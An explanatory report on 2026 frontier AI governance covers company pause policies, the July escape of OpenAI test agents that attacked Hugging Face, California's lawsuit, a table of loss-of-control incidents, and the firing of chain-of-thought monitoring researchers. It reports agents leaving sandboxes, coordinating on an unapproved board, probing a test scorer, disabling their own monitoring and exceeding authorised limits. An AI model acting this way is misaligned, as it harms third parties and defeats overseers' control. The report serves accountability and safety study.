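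Google DeepMind included a similar reservation in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. It presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. OpenAI's clause is more definite because it specifies the event that would justify a change and the steps that would follow.

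### The case for dropping the promise, and the case against

Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for its rewrite. First, its tests could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. Laboratory studies are slower, and more powerful models arrive before they finish. Second, governments had acted slowly. California, New York and the EU had started to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, but the US federal government had shown little interest in safety. Third, no company could meet the highest standards alone. The research institute RAND judged that security capable of stopping the best-resourced state hackers was "currently not possible".

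A lone pause under those conditions could last for years, while the companies with the weakest protections set the pace of development. The careful company would also lose customers, staff and access to the most advanced models, which it needs for safety research. This collective action problem from the race models is a real objection to unilateral pauses, but it depends on the careful company being quite close to its rivals in capability and clearly better at safety. If the gap in safety is small, the world loses little when one company drops out of the lead. A company is also badly placed to judge that gap, because every developer has reason to think its rivals are the careless ones.

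Anthropic said it had considered keeping the promise in name by defining its future safeguards so loosely that it would always pass, but thought this contrary to the spirit of the policy. It announced the change before reaching the higher levels, so nobody caught it breaking the promise. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by arguing that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. He also concedes that people could easily think Anthropic had committed to pausing unilaterally, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

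That concession weakens the argument from honesty. An open revision is better than a secret breach, but for more than two years Anthropic benefited from a promise that people thought was stronger than it was. Customers, recruits and legislators could all have relied on it. The promise mattered most for the time when it would become hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew it when it saw that time coming. The same people can revise its replacement through the same process, so readers should put less trust in the new commitments to delay as well.

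Still, a promise to pause may change what a developer does before it is rewritten. Anthropic says its old policy forced it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, because it could not have launched its next models without them. Anthropic is judging its own policy, but the filters exist, and it would probably have built them more slowly if it could have missed the goal without consequences. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also published similar frameworks within months of the policy's release.

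### When a conditional promise can work

A company that would lose too much by stopping alone might still promise to stop if its rivals do. In the one-off race described earlier, such a promise would fail, because each company does better by going fast whatever the other does. A pause lasts for months, though, so each company can respond if it catches the other cheating.

In an example with invented values, two companies agree to pause for a year. Each month that both pause is worth 2 to each company, and each month that they race is worth 0. A company that secretly trains a model while the other pauses gets 7 a month. If it is caught, the other company resumes and both get 0 from then on.

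| | Total over the year |
|---|---|
| Both keep the promise | 24 |
| One cheats from the start, caught after 3 months | 21 |
| One cheats from the start, caught after 6 months | 42 |

At the start of the pause, checks would deter cheating only if they came more often than about every three and a half months, so quarterly checks would be enough but half-yearly checks would not. A fixed end date is a weakness, because even with quarterly checks, a company with three months left would get 6 by staying honest and 21 by cheating. Ending the pause on a condition, such as both companies passing the same safety test, would be safer.

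The checks are the difficult part. An inspector could learn something from a data centre's power use, but chips answering customers' questions look much like chips training a new model. The inspector would need records of the jobs the chips run and a complete list of the company's data centres, including rented ones. Checking safeguards would mean running the same tests on each company's unreleased models. To protect trade secrets, the inspector could tell rivals only whether each company had passed. Nobody had this kind of access in January 2026, when Brundage and colleagues put the best current audits at the lowest of their four levels. Competition law may be another obstacle, because it restricts agreements among rivals to limit what they produce.

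Anthropic's and OpenAI's conditional clauses do without any of this. Each company decides for itself whether the condition holds.

### The pauses of 2026

Companies did hold back in 2026, mostly after something had gone wrong. OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results, and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) attributes these measures to the July attack on Hugging Face by the company's agents and to early evidence about Astra's hacking ability. Anthropic described its own measures on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a month after it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. It had stopped external tests of hacking ability and paused its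 riskier training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise.

The broadest pause came in September. On the 20th, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other training, testing and tool use for its "most capable models". The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. A few days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for public release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

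| What the company held back | Length | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning for models near release | Two weeks | Over; Astra's release began on 3 September |
| OpenAI: its largest planned run | Until 28 August | Resumed |
| Anthropic: riskier training environments | Several weeks | Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September |
| OpenAI: training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards | OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 |
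| OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date reported | OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 |

The release of GPT-6.2 suggests that OpenAI has lifted at least part of the September pause, since the company could hardly have prepared a new flagship model without testing it. The release does not show when work resumed or whether the new safeguards were in place by then.

None of the companies published a cost for its pause. OpenAI took in roughly $1.5 billion a fortnight in the third quarter, but a two-week delay would have cost it far less than that, because its existing products stayed on sale and it could use the idle chips for other work. The new monitoring may well cost more than the pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the monitoring takes roughly 20% extra computing power and that OpenAI now requires it for its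 most capable training runs. With a fixed number of chips, a year of continuous training with the monitoring would produce about 304 days' worth of work, a loss of 61 days, compared with 14 for the August pause.

A careless company might also have taken the steps OpenAI took in August. OpenAI was under public scrutiny, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) points out, and its agents could have broken into somebody else's systems next. According to The Next Web, OpenAI admitted that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped, so the expensive new monitoring partly corrected an earlier failure. The pause also didn't delay Astra's release for long. OpenAI classed it as Critical for hacking on 1 September and began to release it two days later, limiting its full hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

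OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 is better evidence of care. The company found the faults in its own tests and gave up a launch when it badly needed growth. But those faults would also have annoyed paying customers, who don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so a company that cared only about sales might have held the model back too.

Anyone can check whether a model is on sale, but only the company, and perhaps the data centre's owner, can see whether a training run has stopped. The public accounts of the training pauses come from the developers. OpenAI also decided for itself which of its models were "most capable" and when its safeguards were good enough to resume.

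### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, between OpenAI's two training pauses, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. Version 3.0 of its policy likewise separates what the company will do alone from what it will do only with others. The evaluators would let outsiders see more, but the steps that would slow development depend on other companies and governments.

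Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right", which did not commit his company to anything. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns. His position is consistent, because a company can delay one unsafe model without waiting for others, but it doesn't address the collective action problem.

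Altman's agreement doesn't settle how fast is too fast. Two companies could both claim to be pacing themselves while training their next models as fast as their chips allowed. An inspector would need a measurable limit, such as a cap on the computing power each company may use for its next model until that model passes an agreed test.

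## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and California's lawsuit

The pauses of August and September 2026 followed a series of loss-of-control incidents, in which AI agents acted outside the limits their developer had set. In the best-known incident, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests safely, so outsiders had a rare chance to compare a developer's assurances about its laboratory with what happened there.

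### The attack and who found it

OpenAI was testing how well some experimental models could hack. It ran them as agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that should have kept them off the internet. Hundreds of the agents got out and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
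| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI acknowledges this publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish reports |
| Early September | California opens an investigation |
| 30 September | California serves a subpoena on OpenAI |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" just one day after it connected the attack to its agents, Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports.

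Outside investigators supplied much of the detail. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, published reports on the same day that OpenAI published its own. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack.

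Hugging Face had first concluded that the agents were after the answers to their hacking test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), but METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. In both accounts, the agents broke into another company's systems because of a test.

OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data, while Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Both statements can be true if OpenAI meant its own customers, but someone who read only OpenAI's statement would not know that the agents had accessed anyone's data.

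### What OpenAI had said about its tests

California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI assured the public it ran experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight. OpenAI also allegedly said that its safeguards included robust monitoring and sandboxes strong enough to stop a model from breaking out and causing damage.

OpenAI's later admissions are hard to reconcile with these assurances. In its August report, the company acknowledged that the models had bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet and had compromised parts of its research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also admitted not monitoring its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. Hugging Face had to tell OpenAI about the attack, which would have been unnecessary with constant oversight.

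The two sides therefore agree on much of what happened in July, so the court may spend more time on what OpenAI had promised. "Constant oversight" is California's description of that promise and may be stronger than what OpenAI wrote. If OpenAI wrote only that it monitored its tests, it could argue that it monitored most of them.

OpenAI also has a better excuse for the sandbox than for the monitoring. A developer can sincerely believe that a sandbox is secure because nobody has found the flaw in it. But somebody at the company always knows whether it is monitoring a test, even if the person who writes the public assurance doesn't.

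California alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. If this is true, OpenAI had evidence against its assurance about the sandbox before Hugging Face was harmed.

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for the world, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, whereas California calls it "entirely foreseeable". It could have been both, because an attack of this kind may have been new even though OpenAI had, according to the complaint, warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Calling the attack "unprecedented" also draws attention to the models' abilities and away from the lack of monitoring. OpenAI did concede that agents can do such things "without proper safeguards", which is close to California's argument.

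### California's complaint

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. No other state had yet sued over the agents' attacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. No court has tested his allegations.

The first of the lawsuit's two legal grounds is California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state accuses OpenAI of making misleading statements about safety and of letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.

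The second claim is public nuisance, meaning conduct that interferes with rights shared by a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that unsafe testing has too little value to society to justify the damage it could do to companies, public bodies and anyone who goes online. A public nuisance doesn't have to involve a false statement, so this claim could succeed even if OpenAI's assurances were accurate.

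#### The 80 incidents

The complaint says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint.

OpenAI had no obvious reason to exaggerate this number to an investigator, so the true total is unlikely to be much lower. But IBTimes UK points out that not all 80 losses of control were confirmed cyberattacks. The attorney general's office blurred the difference when it called the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). An agent opening a forbidden web page might count as one incident, as might an agent copying a private database.

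OpenAI says it disclosed many incidents voluntarily and that most were minor, according to a Guardian report that 韓 summarises in *OpenAI被指隱瞞80宗事故 遭加州控告漠視公眾安全*. That may well be right, but on 16 September OpenAI had published a framework for disclosing incidents and promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". If it followed that rule, it must either have been confident that the undisclosed incidents were insignificant or still have been examining them. Outsiders don't have the list of those incidents, so they can't tell which.

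#### The alleged obstruction

California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. The complaint says the company responded to subpoenas with little more than public information, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. NPR reports that the state further accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

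The state sued only 47 days after serving the subpoena announced in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). A large company often needs months to search and review its files, so an incomplete answer after 47 days is weak evidence of obstruction. OpenAI's alleged refusal to give details of all the incidents is harder to excuse, because it had presumably made some kind of list in order to count them.

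#### What the state wants

The state is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged violations and remove the danger. It also wants OpenAI to return money or property it obtained unlawfully, surrender any profits from the violations, and pay civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

The size of the penalties depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 incidents once each, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them, about five minutes of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue. If it counted each misled customer instead, a million customers could mean $5 billion in penalties. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge had counted each misleading communication as a separate violation.

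A court order might change OpenAI's conduct more than a fine would. If a judge ordered OpenAI to monitor every dangerous test and it didn't, the judge could hold the company in contempt.

Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reports that Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November. By early December there were no reports of a ruling or of a formal answer from OpenAI. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint, so the lack of an answer means little.

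### When a voluntary promise becomes unlawful deception

Companies are often free to say nothing about how they work. But if a company describes its practices to customers, the description must not mislead them, even if no law requires those practices.

The main federal rule is the Federal Trade Commission Act's ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under a 1983 policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. California's law is similar. The attorney general has to show that the public was likely to be deceived, but not that any particular customer believed the statement or lost money. Private plaintiffs do have to show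 a loss.

In 2020, for example, the FTC accused the video-call company Zoom of advertising end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the provider from accessing a call's contents, while providing weaker encryption. Zoom was free to sell calls without end-to-end encryption as long as it didn't claim to offer it. The company settled.

How this applies to a safety assurance depends on its wording. Suppose a developer publishes three sentences:

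1. "Safety is at the heart of everything we do."
2. "Our staff monitor every test of a dangerous model."
3. "From January, our staff will monitor every test of a dangerous model."

The first statement is probably too vague to be unlawful, because no fact would prove it false. The second is deceptive if staff left some tests unmonitored and customers care about that. The third is a promise, which a developer can break without having deceived anyone, because plans can change. It is deceptive if the developer never intended to do the monitoring, or if it dropped the plan but left the promise on its website for customers to rely on. By this reasoning, Anthropic took less legal risk by openly rewriting its promise to pause than it would have by quietly ignoring it.

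The vaguest of the three sentences is also the safest for the company. A developer that fears a lawsuit can protect itself by making its assurances vaguer, which would leave outsiders with less to check. Deception law works best alongside rules that require companies to publish specific facts.

OpenAI could also argue that its assurances concerned internal tests, and that a ChatGPT subscriber gets the same product however the company tests its next model. But California's Supreme Court allowed a similar claim in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). A California resident had sued Nike, saying that it made false statements when it publicly defended the working conditions in its suppliers' factories. Those conditions did not affect the shoes, but the court held that a company's factual statements about its own operations can fall under the state's laws on deception when they are made to promote sales. The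 parties settled before any court decided whether Nike's statements were true.

Earlier state lawsuits against OpenAI concerned ChatGPT itself. Florida sued the company and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, and PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists deceptive trade practices and fraudulent misrepresentation among the grounds. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight more states sued on 14 October, alleging that OpenAI had advertised ChatGPT as safe although its design seriously endangered children and other vulnerable people. California's case extends this approach to tests that customers never see, where the people harmed may not be customers.

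### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC is also conducting an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories and the potential dangers of their technology to consumers, a senior official told Reuters on 30 September. Singh, in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*, calls the inquiry the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue AI agents. Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't have been the original reason for it.

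An FTC inquiry could be useful to the public even though it isn't an accusation. Unlike the publishers of private scorecards, the FTC can compel companies to hand over documents and can compare several developers' internal records with their public assurances. But it usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It can order the company to stop, and fines normally follow only if the company breaks that order.

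Iowa's attorney general leads another inquiry, in which 15 states are asking OpenAI for information about the attack.

### Whether OpenAI was singled out

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, told NPR that California's case "appears to single out OpenAI" even though every major AI laboratory had found the same problem. He also said that since the attack, OpenAI had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards.

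He is right that other companies have had the same problem. TRT Haber's *California, Hugging Face saldırısı nedeniyle OpenAI'a dava açtı* cites a BBC report that Anthropic, Meta and Google had all disclosed similar attacks by their models. Weak monitoring also seems to be common. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that nonprofits such as METR have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. Anthropic, Meta and Google all have their headquarters in California, so Bonta could have sued them too.

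The FTC's inquiry covers the industry, not only OpenAI. In November, four advocacy organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under the same Unfair Competition Law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also begins with the Hugging Face attack, but alleges that several companies were reportedly investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of loss-of-control events. These numbers are also allegations, and they cover events that the companies were still investigating.

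California had some reasons to start with OpenAI. Hundreds of the company's agents took part in a single attack, and it reportedly admitted to more than 80 incidents. Bonta also had an agreement with OpenAI, which accepted binding security commitments when he cleared its restructuring in 2025, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). But OpenAI's incident count can't be compared with a rival's, because no rival has published one that uses the same definition.

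Even if California treated OpenAI unfairly by singling it out, that would not make OpenAI's assurances true. The reply may even hurt OpenAI's case, because if every major laboratory had already found its agents hard to contain, OpenAI had more reason to be careful about promising strict control. How much this matters depends on when each company learned of the problem.

### The 2026 incidents and how they became public

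The table covers loss-of-control incidents at four developers. "Unclear" means that public reports leave the date or the discoverer uncertain.

| Developer and target | Event | Made public | Brought to light by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | The victim |
| OpenAI: Australian government sites, including a health database | June | By 23 September | Unclear; known from the press |
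| OpenAI: a University of New Mexico digital library (attempted) | Unclear | By 23 September | Unclear; known from the press |
| OpenAI: US Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau sites | Summer | By 25 September | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: an outside chatbot, contacted during training | 20 September | By 25 September | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: its own monitoring, which agents disabled | Unclear | Early October | OpenAI |
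| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: Philadelphia police, who got a false tip | Unclear | By 12 October | Unclear; the press cited officials |
| Anthropic: Georgia vote counts behind a paywall | Unclear | By mid-November | Unclear; known from the press |
| Google: similar attacks | Unclear | By mid-November | Google |
| Meta: similar attacks | Unclear | By mid-November | Meta |

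The Platkin complaint cites press reports for several of these incidents, and the June date for the Australian one comes from IBTimes UK's account of California's complaint. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that OpenAI disclosed the contacts with US government sites after reviewing its models' behaviour. Reuters reports that outside researchers discovered some incidents before the developers disclosed them, but doesn't specify which incidents.

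The known delays vary widely. The public learned about the chatbot within five days but didn't learn about the Australian incident until 12 to 16 weeks after it happened. Anthropic disclosed the earliest of its three break-ins 13 to 17 weeks after it happened.

Each delay includes the time a company takes to discover an incident and the time it then takes to disclose it. Only the second is evidence about its willingness to disclose. After the agents finished the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI took about a week to work out that they were responsible, and one more day to say so. That week is better evidence about OpenAI's monitoring than about its honesty. Anthropic may have known about its break-ins for months, or it may have found them when it looked in July. The dates of the break-ins and the disclosure fit both possibilities, which would justify very different opinions of the company.

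A company can also have good reasons to delay disclosing an incident. It may need to warn the victim and let them repair the weakness before criminals hear of it. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details. That custom can justify withholding technical details for a while, but it doesn't explain why a company couldn't announce the incident itself.

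OpenAI's quick admission in July is fairly weak evidence of willingness to disclose failures. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and was investigating it, so OpenAI would have risked a much worse scandal by keeping quiet. Its report that agents had disabled their own monitoring is better evidence, because outsiders would have struggled to discover that. But OpenAI published it in October, when California and the FTC were already investigating and might have obtained the same information, so such a failure would have been harder to hide than in the spring.

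The table also omits every incident that a company has kept secret. A developer that discloses 20 incidents after two months each may look worse than one that finds 20, hides 19 and discloses the other within a day. A developer that never looks for incidents may have none to disclose. More than 50 of the incidents OpenAI reportedly admitted to California have no public disclosure date, so an average based on the known cases would probably make the company look quicker to disclose incidents than it is.

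Investigators therefore need to know when each company discovered its incidents, as well as when they happened. The full list that California says OpenAI has withheld might include those dates.

The lawsuit could discourage disclosure, since California drew partly on incidents that OpenAI had revealed voluntarily. Other developers' lawyers may now advise them to publish less. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the state's frontier AI law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, so a developer could legally follow that advice in a similar case. A court could limit this effect by penalising false assurances and concealed incidents more heavily than incidents a company reports promptly.

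## Dismissals and resignations of safety staff in 2026

Employees see much of what a developer keeps from outsiders, so people take notice when safety staff resign or lose their jobs. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, five weeks after it published its report on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. They deny it, and Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

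### What the three worked on

The three worked on monitoring OpenAI's models, according to *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another AI system can read it and may catch an agent planning something forbidden. OpenAI's researchers used these chains of thought to investigate the Hugging Face attack. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper, co-authored by Wang, that called the chain of thought a "rare glimpse into how AI agents make decisions".

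Developers could lose that glimpse if they built models that do more of their reasoning internally, in a form nobody can read. Such models might also perform better. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, reports that staff at several AI companies discussed such designs in the summer of 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid them. Balesni circulated it inside OpenAI, helped write a similar one, and discussed the second proposal with a board member and a senior executive.

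Korbak was on the team that OpenAI assigned to work with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, and he complained internally that METR would not get enough access. Wang had signed a letter calling for slower AI development.

All three were therefore pressing OpenAI to do things that could lose it money or expose its secrets, which would give it a motive to get rid of them. But Korbak and Balesni were in regular contact with outsiders, so OpenAI would also have looked at them early in an honest search for a leak.

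### The leak investigation

The search began with an article in The Information on 1 September, which claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". Within weeks OpenAI was investigating the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete automatically. About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

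OpenAI had reason to worry about its secrets. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* notes that the dismissals came weeks after the arrest of a person accused of bugging sensitive meetings at the company.

The two sides give these answers to the main questions:

| | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Did they mishandle sensitive information? | Yes, against clear policies | No, and they never gave confidential information to outsiders |
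| Could they contact Greenblatt and METR as they did? | Signal was not an approved channel, though its use was not the only reason | Talking to METR was Korbak's job; Balesni had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets first |
| What did Wang do wrong? | It had no problem with her access to an executive's email as such | OpenAI told her she had opened the email repeatedly; she says she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it |
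| Why did OpenAI fire them? | A "significant breach of trust" that goes beyond what they have described | In Balesni's view, for putting safety first |

The two sides largely agree on the basic events. Both accept that there were Signal chats, that Korbak had official dealings with METR, and that Wang had access to the executive's inbox. Financial Express quotes Wang as saying that OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and that its IT staff did not act on her request to remove it.

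The dispute is over whether any of this broke the rules, whether secrets got out, and whether OpenAI would have fired other people for the same conduct. OpenAI has not published its evidence, and the researchers say it never gave them a written explanation of what they had mishandled. The deleted messages can't settle the matter, and even OpenAI may not know what they contained. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. They are a sensible precaution against thieves, but using them also meant losing evidence that might have cleared him.

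An outsider would learn most from how OpenAI treated the other people its security team questioned. If some of them had also used Signal to discuss work with people outside the company and kept their jobs, the stated reason would look like a pretext. The reason would be much more believable if OpenAI had fired a product engineer for the same thing.

It's also possible that neither side is lying. According to the researchers, OpenAI was writing its internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way. Korbak could have followed the rules as he understood them while a security officer sincerely believed the channel was unauthorised. Balesni seems to allow for something like this. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes him as partly wishing it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia".

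### The researchers' letter and OpenAI's reply

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They denied being The Information's source and made three main requests, which Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* summarises. OpenAI should

1. keep its promise to embed outside safety evaluators, and not use the dismissals as an excuse to drop it
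2. preserve the ability to monitor frontier models
3. maintain open dialogue between its safety researchers and the rest of the field

They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

OpenAI replied the next day that it stood by the dismissals, adding "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns". It agreed that keeping models monitorable required a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI, and said it was finalising contracts with outside evaluators.

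OpenAI's agreement to these requests is weak evidence that it meant it, since, as the blog thezvi points out, the company would have expressed support either way. Its later actions are better evidence. Later in October it announced that it had run a pilot with embedded staff from METR and Redwood, so it had not used the dismissals to end that work. OpenAI's reply contained no rules for contact with outsiders, though they would have been easy to write.

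The statement that OpenAI has never fired anyone for raising concerns covers far more than the three cases. It conflicts with Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of his dismissal in 2024, and outsiders can't check either the statement or his account.

In their letter, the researchers credited OpenAI with letting staff disagree openly until the dismissals, and Korbak had earlier posted that he was "very happy" to be allowed to criticise the company in public. People who have just lost their jobs have little reason to flatter their old employer, so this praise is fairly credible. In 2024, however, Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on AI's risks. The culture may have improved after he left, or it may have varied between teams.

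Korbak says that former colleagues are afraid to talk to outside organisations. His evidence is hearsay, and he is a party to the dispute, but such fear is plausible even if OpenAI acted in good faith. An employee who can't tell which of Korbak's conversations led to his dismissal may well avoid all such conversations. Evaluators would then hear less from the people who know where the problems are.

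Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman about the dismissals on 29 October (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They asked what the three dismissed staff had shared, with whom, and why it was a fireable offence. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and set a deadline of 13 November.

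Their letter, citing The New York Times, says that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives allegedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August.

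House Democrats could not compel OpenAI to answer in 2026 because they were in the minority. According to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026), the party takes control of both chambers on 3 January 2027 and gains the power to subpoena. A committee could then demand the investigation file and OpenAI's records of how it treated other staff.

### Resignations at Anthropic and OpenAI

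The most widely read resignation of the year was that of Jacob Coxon, who did not work on safety. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. When he left Anthropic in early September, he wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) put the audience for his posts at 100 million. He called for coordination between companies and suggested that "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities" might be necessary, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

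Anthropic's staff must stay for six months before any of their shares vest, and Coxon quit after four. The company was about to list at around $2 trillion, so giving up his shares there is good evidence that he meant what he said. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, he kept his shares in OpenAI, so he could probably afford the loss more easily than most people. But the ban he suggested would be bad for his OpenAI shares too.

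Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He was worried about what it would do as the race intensified. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes his reasoning: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." Coxon's account is therefore mildly reassuring about Anthropic's conduct during his time there, although he stayed only four months and worked in one part of the company. His warning is a forecast, and outsiders can assess most of it from public evidence on incentives.

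He also wrote that executives and senior researchers among his colleagues choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he hears "the same people express fear privately" (Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*). This is second-hand, but some staff expressed similar fears in public. While still at OpenAI, Balesni posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans.

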